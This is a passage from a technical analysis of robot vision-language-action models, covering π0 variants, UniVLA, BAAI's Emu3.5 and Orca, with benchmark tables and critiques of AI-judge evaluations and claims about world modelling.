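The expert can use the language model's internal activations, but its errors don't update the language model's parameters. When the robot is working, only the expert produces movements, so planning remains fast.

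| | π0 (flow matching) | π0-FAST (tokens) | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps to clear a table equally well | 7.5 times as many | About the same as the combination | – |
| DROID, real tabletop tasks (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| LIBERO, long tasks | 85.2% | 60.2% | 85.8% |

Each training step of the combination takes about 20% more computation, but needing fewer steps saves much more than that. The DROID scores have margins of 0.09, which are too wide to establish a ranking. Pertsch and colleagues had found the opposite order for the first two models on DROID, because π0 often didn't follow its instructions. The LIBERO gap is much larger, but UniVLA also uses FAST and scored 94.0% on the same long tasks, so the gap doesn't come from a general weakness of action tokens.

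Physical Intelligence has kept the combination in a later model, described in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), whose expert has grown to 860 million parameters and which still learns FAST tokens during training. Another team developed a similar design for a laboratory robot. *LabVLA* (2026) reports that they trained on FAST tokens first because training a flow-matching expert on a general language model straight away was unstable. Emu3.5 similarly learns by next-token prediction and can then use diffusion to produce images quickly.

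Other developers are trying to make action tokens fast enough to use on their own. *FASTer* (2025) introduces a learned action tokenizer and generates tokens in blocks. *UniviewVLA* (2026), which follows UniVLA's approach, predicts a few tokens that describe motion instead of all the tokens of extra camera views.

A model can use a shared set of tokens without autoregression. *Unified Diffusion VLA* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses discrete diffusion to generate the tokens of future images and actions together. It reports record results on the CALVIN benchmark at four times the speed of autoregressive methods.

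### Emu3.5's illustrated plans

BAAI also tested its larger model, Emu3.5, on robot tasks, but the model planned the tasks without moving a robot. Given a picture and an instruction, such as to fold a shirt, it produced written steps with a picture of the scene after each one. ChatGPT rated Emu3.5's plans better than those of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in 67.1% of cases and worse in 30.5%, with the rest tied. In a second test, the models generated step-by-step explorations of imaginary places, and ChatGPT rated Emu3.5's better in 65.5% of cases.

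The robot test covered five types of robot and more than 50 tasks. *Emu3.5* reports 331 samples, but the parts it lists (10 photographs, 109 samples from BAAI's validation data and 192 synthetic ones) add up to 311. The lead is too large to be due to chance with either total.

But a large sample can't correct for a judge's bias, and BAAI used only one AI judge, without checking its assessments against people's. A later BAAI paper, *Orca* (2026), shows how much AI judges can differ. Four of them scored predicted pictures of real scenes, and the average for one image model, FLUX.2 [klein], ranged from 29.7 to 70.2 across the judges. Three of the four rated BAAI's model above FLUX.2 [klein], and the fourth rated it below.

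The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image also favoured Emu3.5, because BAAI had fine-tuned Emu3.5 on sequences for exactly these two tasks, while Gemini is a general image generator and editor. BAAI also used Gemini to create the synthetic starting pictures, which could have helped or hurt either model. Even a perfect plan in pictures would not specify how hard to grip the shirt or when to let go.

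### Predicting the next frame or the next state

In the exploration test, the user can give an instruction and Emu3.5 generates the next view. An interactive video model has to do this many times a second. GameNGen, which Google researchers presented in 2024, imitates the game Doom at about 20 frames a second, using diffusion to generate each frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. Emu3.5 uses 1,024 tokens for a 512×512 image, so it would have to generate 20,480 tokens a second to match that rate. In BAAI's optimised software, it generates about 34 tokens a second when producing them one at a time, and about 410 with its discrete diffusion step.

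The comparison is harsh on Emu3.5, which can explore unfamiliar places and describe them in text, while GameNGen is far smaller, produces smaller pictures and covers a single game. Still, token-by-token generation is hundreds of times too slow for this use. GameNGen is autoregressive only in the broad sense. The more recent FLUX 3 lists predicted actions as well as video among its outputs, which suggests that diffusion developers are also aiming at the physical world. BAAI didn't compare Emu3.5 with any interactive video model, so its win over Gemini is weak evidence about which method simulates a world better.

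BAAI's own next step was to stop predicting image tokens. Orca, which it published in June 2026, predicts the features that a fixed image encoder would extract from a future frame. Its training loss has three parts:

L = λ₁ · L_next frame + λ₂ · L_described event + λ₃ · L_answers

The model's training has three parts. The first trains it to predict the features of the next video frame, and the second trains it to predict the features of a frame from an event described in a sentence. The third trains it to answer questions about videos, and is the only part that uses next-token prediction. BAAI attached Stable Diffusion 3.5 to produce pictures and a flow-matching action expert to produce robot movements.

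Orca, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 51.8 on four question-answering tests about motion, space and changing scenes, compared with 30.4 for Emu3 and 29.8 for Emu3.5. Most of Orca's lead comes from its starting point, Qwen3.5, which scored 46.7 by itself. More surprisingly, Emu3.5 did no better than Emu3. In an interview available in English on Geopolitechs, Huang said that, with greater scale, Emu3.5 had begun to show an emergent ability to understand and predict physical dynamics. These scores don't support his claim. However, BAAI tested the chat version of Emu3, which it had trained specifically to answer questions, and more of what Emu3.5 has learned may show in its pictures than in its text answers.

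In tests on a real two-armed robot with unfamiliar objects or surroundings, Orca completed 6% of its attempts and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 completed 5%. BAAI had frozen the main network of both models, and the tests were deliberately hard. Orca also earned slightly more partial credit (32.4 compared with 29.4), but with so few successes it is hard to tell which model is better.

### What carries over from pictures to actions

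Wang and colleagues' experiments with UniVLA are the best evidence on whether skill with pictures helps a robot act. Each version of the model started from Emu3's pre-training on text and images and ended with the same training on actions, so the versions differed only in the stage between.

| Training in between | CALVIN (out of 5) | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 48.5% |
| Predicting actions from other robot data | 0.52 | 43.9% |
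| Predicting images from instructions | 3.79 | 69.8% |
| Predicting video without instructions | 3.59 | 78.9% |
| Predicting video from instructions | 4.61 | 94.2% |

Emu3's ability to generate images helped little with robot control until the model was trained on robot scenes. Training it to predict what happens after an instruction helped most. Training on other robots' actions made the result worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to differences in how the robots encode their movements. Developers can collect much more video than action data because video needs no action labels.

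Huang said in the interview that some other approaches need additional video training stages, and cited Emu3's direct use of discrete codes as proof that autoregression is universal. But UniVLA's best results came from such a stage. In Huang's defence, the stage isn't strictly necessary. The model scored 4.42 on CALVIN without it when it learned to predict images alongside actions, although that still meant learning to predict robot scenes.

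Orca shows a similar benefit without image tokens. Trained only to answer questions, it scored 10.2 on the robot tasks, and adding next-frame prediction raised this to 32.6. Physical Intelligence's π0 folds laundry without generating pictures. A model that generates pictures well therefore won't necessarily control a robot well. Learning to predict how a scene will change helps, but a model can learn this by predicting tokens in order, restoring them by diffusion or predicting continuous features.
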